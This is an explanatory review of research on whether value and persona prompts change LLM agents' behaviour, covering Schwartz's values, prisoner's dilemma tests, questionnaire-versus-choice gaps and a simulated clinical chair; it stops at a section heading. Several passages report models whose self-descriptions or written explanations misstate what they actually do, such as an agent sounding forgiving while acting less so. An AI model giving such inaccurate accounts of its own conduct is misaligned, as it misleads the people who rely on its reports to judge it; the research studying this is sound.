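# Do value prompts reliably shape the behaviour of LLM agents, and how can this be tested across models and personas?

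## What is a value prompt, and what would count as it working?

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text, and it can take on many characters. Developers usually choose the character with a system prompt, which is text placed before a conversation or task that tells the model who it is and how to behave. A value prompt is all or part of a system prompt that describes what the agent cares about, such as fairness, power or tradition. Companies write value prompts to shape how their products behave, and social scientists write them so that a model can stand in for people who hold those values. Both groups assume that describing values will affect what the agent does. Experimenters have begun to test this assumption by giving many characters to many models and counting their choices.

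### How an agent reads its system prompt

A program that uses a language model sends it a request and gets text back. The model keeps no memory between requests. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, calls the service stateless: the program resends the full conversation every time, together with the system prompt. (A feature in beta lets the service hold the conversation for a few minutes, so that the program sends only what is new.)

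An agent adds a loop to this exchange. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The program sends the model the system prompt, the task and a list of available actions. The model replies with an action, such as a database search or a move in a game. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the text and sends all of it back to the model. The model therefore receives the value prompt again at every step, but the prompt makes up a shrinking share of the text. When the text nears the model's limit, many agents replace the history with a summary, which is called compaction. Anthropic also reports that models recall details less accurately as the text grows.

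A value prompt does not change the trained network. It influences the agent only through a few sentences, which compete with the task, the tools and everything that has happened so far. How much those sentences affect behaviour depends partly on training, which differs between companies. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, for instance, describes a chain of command that covers instructions from the company, developers and users.

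### Values, personality, biography and rules

A persona is the character that a prompt assigns, and researchers have used the term for very different things. For example, the developer of an agent that buys supplies for a hospital could write any of the following.

| Kind of text | Example | What the model still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Value prompt | "You care about fairness. A good deal leaves both sides with a decent share." | Which offers are fair, and what fairness is worth in money |
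| Personality description | "You are warm, patient and slow to take offence." | Whether a patient buyer gives way or holds out |
| Biography | "You grew up above your parents' grocery and have bought for hospitals for twenty years." | What such a life leads a person to want |
| Behavioural rule | "Open every negotiation by offering to split the savings equally." | Very little |

Psychologists make some of the same distinctions about people. In *Personality Traits and Personal Values*, Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi describe traits as how someone tends to feel, think and behave, and values as what someone is motivated to pursue. For example, we call people creative because they do creative things, but someone can value creativity without ever acting on it. The paper pools 60 studies and finds consistent links between traits and values, though most are not large. So even in people, values are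 a weaker guide to behaviour than the word suggests, and it would be odd to hold a one-paragraph prompt to a stricter standard without saying so.

Published experiments cover the whole range of value prompts. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) used personality descriptions such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) gave its agents backstories. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) combined high-level values with concrete preferences in personas for agents that use websites. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) replaced description with a list of six choices that the agent had supposedly already made about dividing points with another participant, and a statement that these choices reflect its preferences. In one of the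 six, the options ranged from 100 points for the agent and 50 for the other participant to 50 for the agent and 100 for the other participant.

These differences affect what a result can show. If a persona combines "you value fairness" with "you prefer equal splits" and the agent then splits equally, the value may have contributed nothing. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) left roles and behavioural rules out of their personas for this reason, since an order such as "always read before talking" would trivially carry over to a new task. Even so, some of their personality descriptions named something close to an available action. A persona that "prefers learning through conversation" had talking as one of its options, and it stayed in character across tasks better than any other persona. The difference between describing an agent and instructing it is a matter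 of degree, which is a reason to test a persona piece by piece, as *Consistent but Biased* (2026) does for agents that chair a group making clinical decisions.

### Schwartz's ten basic values

Anyone can make up a list of values, but several experiments borrow the same one. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. That separates them from norms and attitudes, which usually concern particular actions or objects. He identifies ten, and sorts nine of them into four groups:

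- Self-transcendence covers universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) and benevolence (the welfare of the people one deals with often).
- Self-enhancement covers power (status, and control over people and resources) and achievement (success by social standards).
- Openness to change covers self-direction (independent thought and action) and stimulation (novelty and challenge).
- Conservation covers security (safety and stability), conformity (restraint of impulses that might upset others) and tradition (respect for inherited customs).

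Hedonism, the pursuit of pleasure, shares elements of openness and self-enhancement. The ten values form a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, as seeking success and seeking authority support each other. Values on opposite sides conflict, so someone intent on personal success will often get in the way of others who need help. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from 67 nations.

The circle is useful in experiments because it predicts how a prompt should affect several values at once. If a benevolence prompt works as benevolence does in people, it should also raise universalism scores somewhat and lower power and achievement scores. An agent that scores higher only on benevolence may just be matching a keyword.

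Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, turned the ten definitions into ten prompts. Each asks the model to imagine being a person who greatly values, say, power, and then gives Schwartz's definition: "You value social status and prestige, and control or dominance over people and resources." They ran the prompts on seven open-weight models, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 235B, all well behind today's strongest. Prompts that only named the value produced the expected oppositions less consistently than prompts that included the definition, so describing an experiment as using "a power prompt" leaves out wording that affects the results. *Human Values Matter* (2026) uses the same ten values to set the outlook of residents in a simulated community.

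Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later divided the same circle into 19 narrower values in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*. Hyland, Newsham and Prince used both versions of the theory in *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz’s Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, prompting GPT-4o mini with the earlier ten values and scoring its questionnaire answers on the 19.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

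To see values in conduct, an experimenter needs a situation in which different values lead to different acts. The most common choice is a game for two players, who each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to cooperate or to defect. The usual payoffs are:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 for the agent, 3 for the other | 0 for the agent, 5 for the other |
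| Agent defects | 5 for the agent, 0 for the other | 1 for the agent, 1 for the other |

In a single round, an agent always scores higher by defecting. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. But if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Repeating the game can change which strategy earns more, because each player can respond to the other's earlier moves. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the agent's previous move. Over ten rounds, an agent that always cooperates earns 30 points, and one that always defects earns 14. Always defecting still earns more if the opponent ignores the agent's moves. It earns 50 points instead of 30 against an opponent that always cooperates, and 10 instead of 0 against one that always defects.

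The game is inexpensive to run and easy to score by the share of rounds in which the agent cooperates. But cooperation is a less direct measure of values than it seems. Valuing benevolence plausibly leads to more cooperation. Valuing power could lead to defection, but an ambitious player facing a tit-for-tat opponent does best by cooperating, and valuing tradition doesn't imply either choice.

The game's instructions also matter. *SODE* (2026), a study of social dynamics among agents, states the exact number of rounds and sets the goal of maximizing the total score. A value prompt added to these instructions has to compete with an explicit objective, and knowing which round is last gives a calculating player a reason to defect in it. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) instead gives the model a probability that play continues, along with up to ten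 recent rounds. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* calls the two moves GREEN and BROWN to reduce the chance that a model recognizes the textbook game and answers based on its training data.

### What "reliable" asks of a prompt

A reliable value prompt changes an agent's behaviour in the intended direction by enough to matter. Researchers have to specify that direction before the runs begin, or any change can count as success. They should compare the agent with the same agent without the value prompt, and measure what it does rather than how it describes itself in a questionnaire. They also need to judge the size of the effect, because a statistically significant effect can be too small to matter. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) described the prisoner's dilemma to Claude Haiku 4.5 in several ways. The largest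 difference in cooperation was 3.3 percentage points, which was statistically significant, but few developers would find a value prompt with an effect that small worth using.

The effect should also appear on different models. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) had models divide a sum of money with a passive partner, under system prompts taken from several commercial assistants. Grok's prompt made the Gemini and GPT models substantially more generous, while Claude's splits did not change significantly between system prompts. These were not value prompts, but a value prompt's effect on one model likewise cannot be assumed to hold for others.

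If a value prompt works, changing the wording, task or opponent should also make either no difference to the agent's behaviour or only a sensible one. Ye and colleagues gave agents a persona that was strategic and out to maximize its payoff, and varied only the layout of the text. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated in 98% of rounds with the persona in plain prose and in 23% with the persona as a descriptive list. For DeepSeek V3.2, the largest gap between layouts was under 8 percentage points. A team that tested GPT-5.2 with only the prose version would have correctly reported almost complete cooperation, but would have missed that a change of layout could remove most of it. The effect of a new opponent is harder to judge, since a fair-minded agent may well treat a cheat differently from a partner. In that case, the test is whether the agent's behaviour changes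 in the ways the value would lead one to expect.

Finally, the effect should last. Ten rounds of a game are a short test for an agent that takes hundreds of steps in a working day and has its context compacted several times. Wang and colleagues used a four-stage task but wiped the agent's context between stages, so their results can't show whether a persona fades.

A prompt can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the same study, personas had a large effect within a single task story (the setting in which a task is described). With Llama 3.1 70B in a medical investigation, success rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona. The experimenters then trained a classifier to recognize the ten personas from behaviour in one story and tested it on another story with the same available actions. It picked the right persona 10.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

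### The share of variance

Many studies express the comparison as a share of variance, often written η² (eta squared), which is the fraction of the variation in behaviour that goes with one factor, such as the persona or the model. For example, several models might each play a game under several personas, with cooperation differing from run to run. If every model cooperates often under the fairness persona and seldom under the power persona, most of the variation goes with the persona. Most of it goes with the model if one model nearly always cooperates and another hardly ever does, whatever the prompt. Some variation will go with particular combinations, as when a prompt works on only one model, and some is chance. Wang and colleagues found that for the three ways of gathering information in their task (reading, talking and running tests), the task story accounted for 5 to 31 times as much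 variance as the persona. The share depends on what the experimenters chose to vary. Ten personas that barely differ will account for a small share even on a model that follows each of them exactly. There is also more than one formula for calculating the share.

### Who needs the answer

Someone deploying an agent only has to make it work in one job, on the current model and whatever model replaces it next year. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* tells developers that even a single sentence assigning a role makes a difference. It also advises them to treat a technique described for one model as measured on that model, and to check it again before using it on another. A developer who distrusts value prompts can use behavioural rules instead, but detailed rules break in situations that nobody foresaw. Anthropic warns against brittle hard-coded logic in prompts, as well as guidance too vague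 to act on. Sooner or later the hospital's buyer will meet a supplier who does something no rule mentions, and a value prompt is appealing because it might still apply then.

Researchers simulating people cannot use rules instead, because telling agents to cooperate first and then reporting that they cooperate would build the result into the experiment. Yehudai and colleagues hope to use value-prompted models as a cheap testing ground for psychological theories. For that, the links between values and conduct must resemble those in people, and the result must not depend on an arbitrary choice of layout. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose matching the amount of checking to how the result will be used. A simulation meant to suggest hypotheses needs modest checks, one meant to explain a group's behaviour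 needs stronger ones, and one meant to guide policy needs the most.

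## Do value prompts change what an agent does, or only what it says?

The most extensive evidence that value prompts work comes from Yehudai and colleagues, who asked seven models more than five million questions. The answers changed a great deal with the value in the prompt. In the first test, the models answered yes or no to statements about politics, ethics, religion and personality, including one about whether they like following their favourite sports teams. Prompting Qwen3 235B with values from opposite sides of Schwartz's circle led to opposing patterns of agreement. This happened with conservation and openness to change, and with self-enhancement and self-transcendence.

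The harder test was a comparison with people. People differ in which value matters most to them, and up to 53% have no dominant value, so the team built artificial populations by mixing answers from different prompts. The mix that worked best on average weighted the ten value prompts by how often each value dominates in human samples, and filled the remaining 53% with answers from the same model without a value prompt.

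The team then calculated two scores, both out of 100. The first measures how closely the relationships between a model's values match those found in people. The models filled in a 40-item questionnaire, rating how much they resembled the people it described. The team used the correlations between the ten values to draw a map that places values close together if they rise and fall together, then rotated and scaled it to fit the same map for people. The seven models scored between 76.8 and 88.4, and all reproduced the circle.

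The second score measures how closely the correlations between each value and each behaviour in the artificial population match those in published human studies. The models' averages ranged from 45.8 for Llama 3 8B to 68.0 for Qwen3 235B. The two scores use different formulas, so the drop from the first score doesn't prove that the models reproduce values better than they reproduce the links between values and behaviour, but 45.8 is still a loose match.

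Most of these "behaviours" are also questionnaire answers. One scale measures general tendencies to help and share, another asks how often the respondent does certain everyday things, a third measures personality, and a fourth asks how likely the respondent is to donate to various causes. Only the Paired Charity Game, in which respondents weigh money for themselves against contributions to others, comes close to testing a choice. It also produced the best match with people, averaging 77.7 across models, while the scale on helping and sharing produced the worst, at 39.1. So the match did not simply weaken as the tests moved from self-description towards choice. Still, a model has no money to lose in such a game, and none of the five tests had it act as an agent.

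### Does the model only repeat its prompt?

Much of this could happen without any change in behaviour. The power prompt describes someone who wants status and control, and the model then answers a questionnaire about whether it resembles such a person. It could give the expected answers by matching the questionnaire's wording to the prompt.

Some of the answers are hard to explain that way. Yehudai and colleagues found that models agreed more with conservative political views under conservation and self-enhancement prompts than under the other two groups of prompts, which is also the pattern in people. The conservation result may be unsurprising, since a prompt about respecting inherited customs is already close to a conservative opinion. But the self-enhancement prompts are about status, control and success, and contain no political opinion. Prompts for universalism and benevolence also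 led to similar preferences among charitable causes, as did prompts for tradition and conformity, although none of the prompts mentioned charities. The match with human donors was only moderate, at 45.2 on average.

The team also replaced the value prompt with a values questionnaire that a value-prompted model had filled in, and left each model to work out what such a respondent would do. Average agreement with the human links between values and behaviour fell from 59.0 to 41.5, but the models differed widely. GPT-OSS 120B scored 67.6, slightly better than with the value prompt, while Qwen3 235B scored 16.8 and Flan-T5-XXL 18.2. Evidently, some models could infer a value from a list of answers and apply it to new questions, while others needed the value stated explicitly.

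These results suggest that the model does more than repeat its prompt, but they do not show that a prompted value guides its actions. A model trained on human writing could have learned how people who care about status tend to vote. It can use that knowledge to answer a questionnaire in character without using it when carrying out a task.

### How steady the answers are

Questionnaire scores also change for reasons unrelated to values. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave personality questionnaires to 25 open-source models and collected over two million responses. They shuffled the questions into 250 orders and set the models' sampling to be as predictable as possible. Reordering alone could shift the scores considerably. Larger models were steadier, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations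 above 0.3 on a five-point scale.

Several changes that seemed likely to reduce the variation in the models' answers failed to do so. Replacing questions about human experiences with questions suited to a language model left the variation about the same. Letting the models reason in writing before they answered usually increased it, because they wrote different justifications on different runs, which led to different answers. Personas had mixed effects. Models playing a Buddhist monk gave more consistent answers than the default assistant, while models playing a character with schizophrenia gave less consistent ones.

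This instability makes a single questionnaire in a single order a poor way to measure a small effect, since a difference of a few tenths of a point could come from the order of the questions. It isn't evidence that persona prompts fail, because the personas did move average scores in the expected direction. An antisocial character, for instance, scored lower on agreeable traits and higher on callous ones.

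### A model's own values and its choices

Many studies that report a gap between what models say and what they do tested models without a value prompt. They compare the values a model states on a questionnaire with the choices it makes, both by default. A weak correlation means the questionnaire predicts those choices poorly, but it does not show whether a value prompt would change them.

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) tested the models' own values in this way with a method called ValueActionLens. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics to make 132 scenarios, such as work in India, and tested 56 values in each. A model first stated whether it agreed with the value, then chose between an action that expressed the value and one that rejected it. In one case, a model rejected social power at work but chose to make the team's decisions and hold everyone to its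 own timelines. Across seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, the chosen action contradicted the model's statement in 14% to 19% of cases.

The gap looks much larger on the researchers' main measure, the F1 score, where 1 is perfect agreement. Average scores ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o mini. The score ignores all the cases in which a model endorsed a value and then acted on it. It depends on the rejected values, which make up only 20% to 30% of the responses, and Shen and colleagues put the score for random guessing at about 0.3. The raw percentages, in contrast, make the gap look too small. If a model endorsed 75% of values in each task, with no connection between the two, its answers would still agree 62.5% of the time. The direction of the mismatches is more informative. Of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 1,421 mismatches, 1,385 were cases in which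 it rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, ran a similar comparison with a human control group. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, had GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 write an action to suit each of the ten Schwartz values, and arranged the actions into 15,000 questions with four options. Questionnaire scores correlated with choices at 0.32 for ten models without a value prompt and at 0.41 for 47 people, so a weak link between stated values and choices is not unique to models. The models' choices were much more uniform than people's. Every pair of models made nearly identical choices overall, with correlations of at least 0.99, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Rewording the instructions changed the models' questionnaire scores by an average of 9.3% and their choices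 by 2.5%.

For personality, the evidence on models' own traits is at least as discouraging. *The Personality Illusion* tested 12 models on five tasks that psychologists use to measure risk-taking, social bias, two forms of honesty, and sycophancy (giving way to someone else's opinion). Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, about what chance would produce. The largest Qwen model did better, with 82% of all its links running in that direction.

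One possible explanation is that human personality terms don't fit language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 questions about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times, and 151 people rated samples of the models' actual replies. The questionnaire passed the usual checks of internal consistency, but across its five scales the models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average. Verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40. On guardedness, the trait on which the raters were most consistent, the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded.

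Contreras tested whether models that call themselves cautious behave more cautiously than other models. A developer with a value prompt wants to know whether one model behaves differently with the prompt than without it. The prompt can have a large effect even when the correlation between self-description and behaviour across models is zero, so these results are mainly a warning against checking a prompt with a questionnaire.

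### When a questionnaire does predict behaviour

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group to *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether the earlier result arose because the questions were too broad. In people, broad traits rarely correlate with specific behaviours above 0.20, so a model that behaved just like a person might also have seemed inconsistent. The follow-up therefore asked 11 models about the specific behaviours it then measured. For example, it asked whether a model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game, where a personality questionnaire might ask whether the model is cautious.

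When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as people's intentions predict theirs, with an average correlation of 0.40. The Big Five personality traits did not predict behaviour at all. The average falls to 0.25 if it includes a test of implicit bias, on which models that reported stronger intentions to avoid stereotypes gave more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this reversal, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. The correlation also varied widely between models, from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

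The researchers then moved the task to a fresh conversation, where the model could no longer see its questionnaire answers. The link between answers and behaviour disappeared for sycophancy but survived for honesty and implicit bias, where the model's behaviour was more repeatable from one conversation to the next. So part of the earlier success came from the questionnaire acting as a prompt. Models that had just evaluated a policy, such as avoiding losses, tended to adopt it without being asked.

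If an agent fills in a values questionnaire and then plays a game in the same conversation, the questionnaire becomes part of the treatment. An agent that says it values fairness and then splits the money equally may be following its questionnaire answer rather than the value prompt. Running the questionnaire and the game in separate conversations avoids this problem. It is also closer to normal use, since few deployed agents fill in a questionnaire before they start work.

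### Prompted personas in words and in choices

Studies that assign the model a persona address the question more directly, but their results disagree. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek V3 on their own values and on assigned ones. When asked to pick the option that best expressed a given value, the models picked the intended one 88.7% of the time on average. When asked to answer as a person who strongly endorsed the value, every model was less accurate. Gemini's accuracy fell the most, by 3.9% on average and by 6.6% for the value of achievement.

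Huang and colleagues call this decline role-play resistance. But guessing would give 25%, so even with the decline, the assigned value decided most of the answers. The result may also overstate how well the prompts work, because the models that wrote the options were told to make each one express a particular value, and the wording sometimes gives the value away. In one question about separated parents, an option has the parent remind the other of "the family traditions and values" they had agreed to uphold. A model prompted to value tradition could pick that option just by matching the word.

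*The Personality Illusion* removed that clue, and the effect mostly disappeared. The experimenters gave the 12 models an agreeable persona and measured sycophancy. Each model answered a moral dilemma with no correct answer, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion and could change its answer. They also gave the models a self-control persona and measured risk-taking by how many cards a model turned over in a game where most cards brought a small gain and a few brought a large loss. If a persona changes behaviour, the behaviour should help predict whether the persona was present. Self-reported agreeableness on questionnaires predicted the agreeable persona easily, with a coefficient between about 3.6 and 4.4 depending on how the experimenters phrased the persona, where zero means no predictive value. The coefficient for sycophancy under the same persona was between −0.05 and 0.32, and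 the coefficient for risk-taking under the self-control persona was between −0.14 and 0.20.

These tasks may not have been a fair test of the personas. An agreeable person need not abandon a moral judgement because a stranger disagrees, and in people the link between agreeableness and any one behaviour is weak. *ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by first testing its tasks on people. It kept 11 short decision problems in which people's choices correlated with their questionnaire answers for the matching trait, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.54. In each problem, the respondent gives a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to hand over, and then explains it in about 50 words. Most of the 14 models still followed an assigned persona more consistently in questionnaires than in these decisions. The scoring probably understates the difference, because GPT-5.4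 graded the number and the explanation together, and a model can sound in character in its explanation even if its number doesn't fit the persona.

Yang and colleagues narrowed the gap between models' questionnaire answers and their decisions by having each model first write down what its traits were, which of them the situation involved, and how to act consistently with them. The gap shrank for 12 of the 13 models with results for both conditions. One interpretation is that the models had the information all along but did not apply it until the task called for it. However, the added step also told them to aim for consistency, which an ordinary value prompt doesn't do. A gap can also be small because a model's questionnaire answers and decisions both stay close to the middle of the scale. This was the case for the smallest Qwen3 model, which had a gap of 0.189, compared with 0.445 for people.

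Kocielnik and colleagues also tried giving the models personas, which made their questionnaire answers more consistent across conversations but did not bring their behaviour into line with those answers. A developer who checked such an agent by asking about its character would get consistent but misleading answers.

### Choices that experimenters scored directly

Other experiments observe what the agent does instead of giving it a questionnaire. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, agents shopped and booked on test websites with and without value prompts. Without a prompt, they tended to take a default, usually the first option on the screen. With one, they often switched to something that fitted the value, choosing organic products under universalism, applying discounts under frugality and preferring family businesses under tradition. They stopped looking once they had found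 an item they could justify under the value. Promotional labels on the page shortened the search further, in GPT-4o's case from an average of 5.86 steps to 2.6.

A prompt can also have too strong an effect. In a small case study, *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) gave GPT-4o a character with self-direction at 0.9 on a scale up to 1 and varied hedonism from 0.2 to 0.6. The character was an IT professional choosing how to spend the evening after an exhausting day. Across 100 trials, it almost always went to the gym when hedonism was 0.5 or below, and it went 93% of the time at 0.6. Real people with a strong sense of self-direction often stay home and rest. The prompt would pass a simple test of whether it changed the choice, but it would simulate a person poorly.

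Chess can be used to test both whether a prompt changes behaviour and whether the change is the intended one. The prompts in *Do Prompted Strategic Personas Influence Decision Making in Large Language Models?* (2026) named playing styles rather than values, but like value prompts, they required the model to turn a short description into action, in this case a move. The experiment used 800 model calls on 199 positions, with a neutral prompt and three personas. Each call started from a set position, so an early mistake could not affect later moves, as it would in a full game. A search program judged the quality of each move, and separate measures tracked attack, defence and captures.

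The aggressive persona chose the same move as the neutral prompt 26% of the time, the defensive persona 17%, and the beginner who counts pieces 29.5%. These figures should be compared with how often the neutral prompt repeats its own move, because a model that picks at random among several reasonable moves will vary even when the prompt stays the same. The evidence on style is clearer. The aggressive persona scored highest on attack, as intended, but played less accurately than the neutral prompt. The defensive persona made the best moves overall, with 70.5% rated best or good. Some personas followed their named style more closely than others, which a developer would miss by checking only whether the moves had changed.

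### Which parts of a persona reach a decision

*Consistent but Biased* provides the most detailed evidence on how a persona affects a consequential choice. The experimenters simulated a hospital department in which seven agents discussed 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck, and one agent chaired the meeting and ruled on each case. Every time, they replayed the case reports and risk assessments word for word from earlier runs. They changed only the prompts of the chair and its deputy, making the chair autocratic, avoidant or consultative, or giving it no persona. The chair ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro in October 2026.

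The experimenters wrote each persona twice. One version gave behavioural rules, such as to rule quickly and brush objections aside. The other described only temperament. For instance, the autocratic chair hears disagreement as a personal challenge, and the avoidant one thinks first about who will take the blame. The experimenters banned words such as "surgery", "test", "family", "delay" and "objection" from the temperament versions, so that the chair could not reach a ruling by matching words in the prompt to words in the case.

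| Persona and measure | No persona | Behavioural rules | Temperament only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocratic: operate now | 57% | 93% | 77.5% |
| Autocratic: tests ordered per run | 2.8 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Autocratic: warning signs left unaddressed | 50.0% | 71.8% | 50.1% |
| Autocratic: plan includes a fallback | 98% | 40% | 100% |
| Avoidant: operate now | 57% | 2% | 15% |
| Avoidant: tests ordered per run | 2.8 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
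| Avoidant: family involved in the decision | 0% | 78% | 7.5% |

Temperament alone changed the rulings. It had 57% of the autocratic rules' effect on operating immediately and 76% of the avoidant rules' effect. This is the best available answer to the claim that prompted agents only echo their prompts, because the outcome is a decision between options that the prompt never mentioned.

But only part of each character came through. Temperament affected how soon the chair committed to a decision and how much it checked first. The autocratic chair did not ignore warning signs or drop its fallback plan, although its description said it tends to stop weighing evidence once it has formed a view. The avoidant chair did not push the decision onto the family, although its description said it likes to spread responsibility around. Each of these actions would violate a norm of good medical practice,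 and the experimenters suggest that the model's safety training may suppress them. Rules that explicitly named the actions did produce them. So a prompt that only describes a character may produce milder behaviour than its author intended.

Rules did not always work either. Under its rules, the avoidant chair was supposed to prefer treatment without an operation, but it chose that in only 3% of runs. In 95% it asked for more tests first, and in most of those it still expected to operate eventually. The consultative chair had to revise its plans when someone raised a reasonable objection, but it still operated immediately in 52% of runs, which was not detectably different from the rate without a persona.

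The personas also made the department look more dependable than it was. Without a persona, the chair gave the same ruling in all three runs for half of the cases. That rose to 85% with the autocratic rules and 90% with the avoidant ones. But each set of rules led the chair to one ruling in nearly every case, so chance alone would have produced 81% and 86%. In one case, a 75-year-old man had trouble walking and signs of both a compressed spinal cord and excess fluid in the brain. The chair without a persona gave three different rulings in three runs. The autocratic chair chose neck surgery every time, and none of its rulings mentioned the fluid. The man's real doctors had also operated on his neck first, but his walking got worse over the following year and they had to drain the fluid.

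Both the chair's and the deputy's prompts changed, so these effects can't be attributed to either role alone. The cases may also have been in the model's training data. When GPT-5.6 Terra played both roles on ten of the cases, the autocratic and avoidant rules shifted decisions in the same directions as before.

Temperament affected the chair's rulings, while agreeableness hardly affected sycophancy in *The Personality Illusion*, most plausibly because the tasks differed. An impatient or fearful temperament bears directly on whether to commit now or wait, and the evidence in many of the chair's cases supported either ruling. Being kind has a much looser connection to changing one's answer to a moral dilemma. This explanation is tentative because nobody has run both tests on the same models, and the studies also differed in other ways. The chair's descriptions were several sentences about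 motives, whereas the earlier personas were built from trait keywords, and the models were more than a year apart.

### When the reasons and the choice diverge

Agents usually explain their decisions, but judging a value prompt by those explanations is risky, as Sun and Zhang (2026) show in *Persona Vectors in Games*. They mostly changed the model's internal activity directly, a technique called activation steering, rather than relying on prompts. They had Qwen 2.5 7B answer 50 moral dilemmas, sometimes instructing it to be altruistic and sometimes instructing it not to be. They recorded the network's activity as it processed each answer, then subtracted the average for the selfish answers from the average for the altruistic ones. This gave them a direction in the network's activity that is associated with altruism. Adding a multiple of it while the model plays a game pushes the model towards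 altruistic behaviour.

Steering the model towards altruism mostly changed its words and actions together. In the dictator game, where one player divides $100 and the other has no say, the model gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it. In its explanations, it almost stopped using the word "utility" and used "kind" about once per answer. In a game about making amends for a past loss, its words and actions changed by different amounts. Under the strongest steering, GPT-4.1 mini's ratings of the model's altruism tripled, while the amount offered rose by only 50%.

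Steering the model toward forgiveness made its explanations more forgiving but its choices less so. In a trust game, the model decided how much money to send to a partner who had betrayed it before. As steering increased, the model talked more about rebuilding confidence, which the judge rated as highly forgiving. But it sent a cautious sum of around $30, a less forgiving choice than it made without steering. Someone who read only the explanations would have concluded that the steering worked.

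This result comes from one small model under an unusual intervention, so we can't infer from it how often value prompts have the same effect. Sun and Zhang also tested ordinary prompts, and found that instructions to be altruistic raised both the ratings and the giving, while instructions to be self-interested left the ratings much the same as with no instruction.

Using another model as the judge adds a further risk, because it may agree with a model's account of itself where human readers would not. In Contreras's data, the models' descriptions of their own responsiveness (how well they adapt to and engage with a request) correlated at 0.53 with the ratings of three judge models but at only 0.18 with those of people who read the same replies. The data cover only 25 models, so this difference is suggestive. In a game, the experimenter can avoid the problem by scoring the amount sent or the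 move played, and reporting any rating of the explanation separately.

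## How do prompted values change play against opponents and in groups?

In most of the tests so far, the agent made its decision alone. An opponent makes a prompt's effect harder to measure, because the agent's move influences the opponent's next move, which the agent then responds to. A small difference between two personas can therefore grow over a game. Suppose the opponent plays grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the agent first defects and then defects for the rest of the game. An agent with a 1% chance of defecting in any round will cooperate in all ten rounds of a game about 90% of the time. With a 5% chance, it will do so about 60% of the time, so a difference of 4 percentage points per round becomes a difference of about 30 points over the game.

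Agents with very different values can also play the same way. A vengeful agent and a forgiving one respond differently to betrayal, but if the opponent never defects, both may cooperate in every round and end with the same score.

### Fixed strategies, copies, other models and people

Experimenters can choose between four kinds of opponent. One is a fixed strategy, such as tit-for-tat, which is a short program that always answers the same moves in the same way. Few real partners are this predictable, but if two personas play differently against the program, the difference comes from the agent or from chance.

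It is easy to use a copy of the same model as the opponent, but a new prompt then often changes both players at once, and play between models can amplify the effect of even a change in a persona's format. Copies can also seem to respond to each other when they do not. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, found an example in a game about companies racing to develop AI. Both copies of Claude Opus 5 tended to play unsafe when the stated risk was low and safe when it was high. Each copy's move therefore tended to match its opponent's previous move, which looks like reciprocity even though neither copy was following the other.

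If the opponent is a different model, it has its own habits, so either player may be responsible for a cooperative result. People are the most relevant opponents for an agent that will deal with customers or colleagues, but also the most expensive. None of the experiments below used live human opponents, although two compared the agents' play with games that people had played. In some experiments, the agent has no live opponent and only chooses one move from a described position. This measures the prompt's direct effect but not how the game would continue after that move.

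### Twenty characters and a friendly opponent

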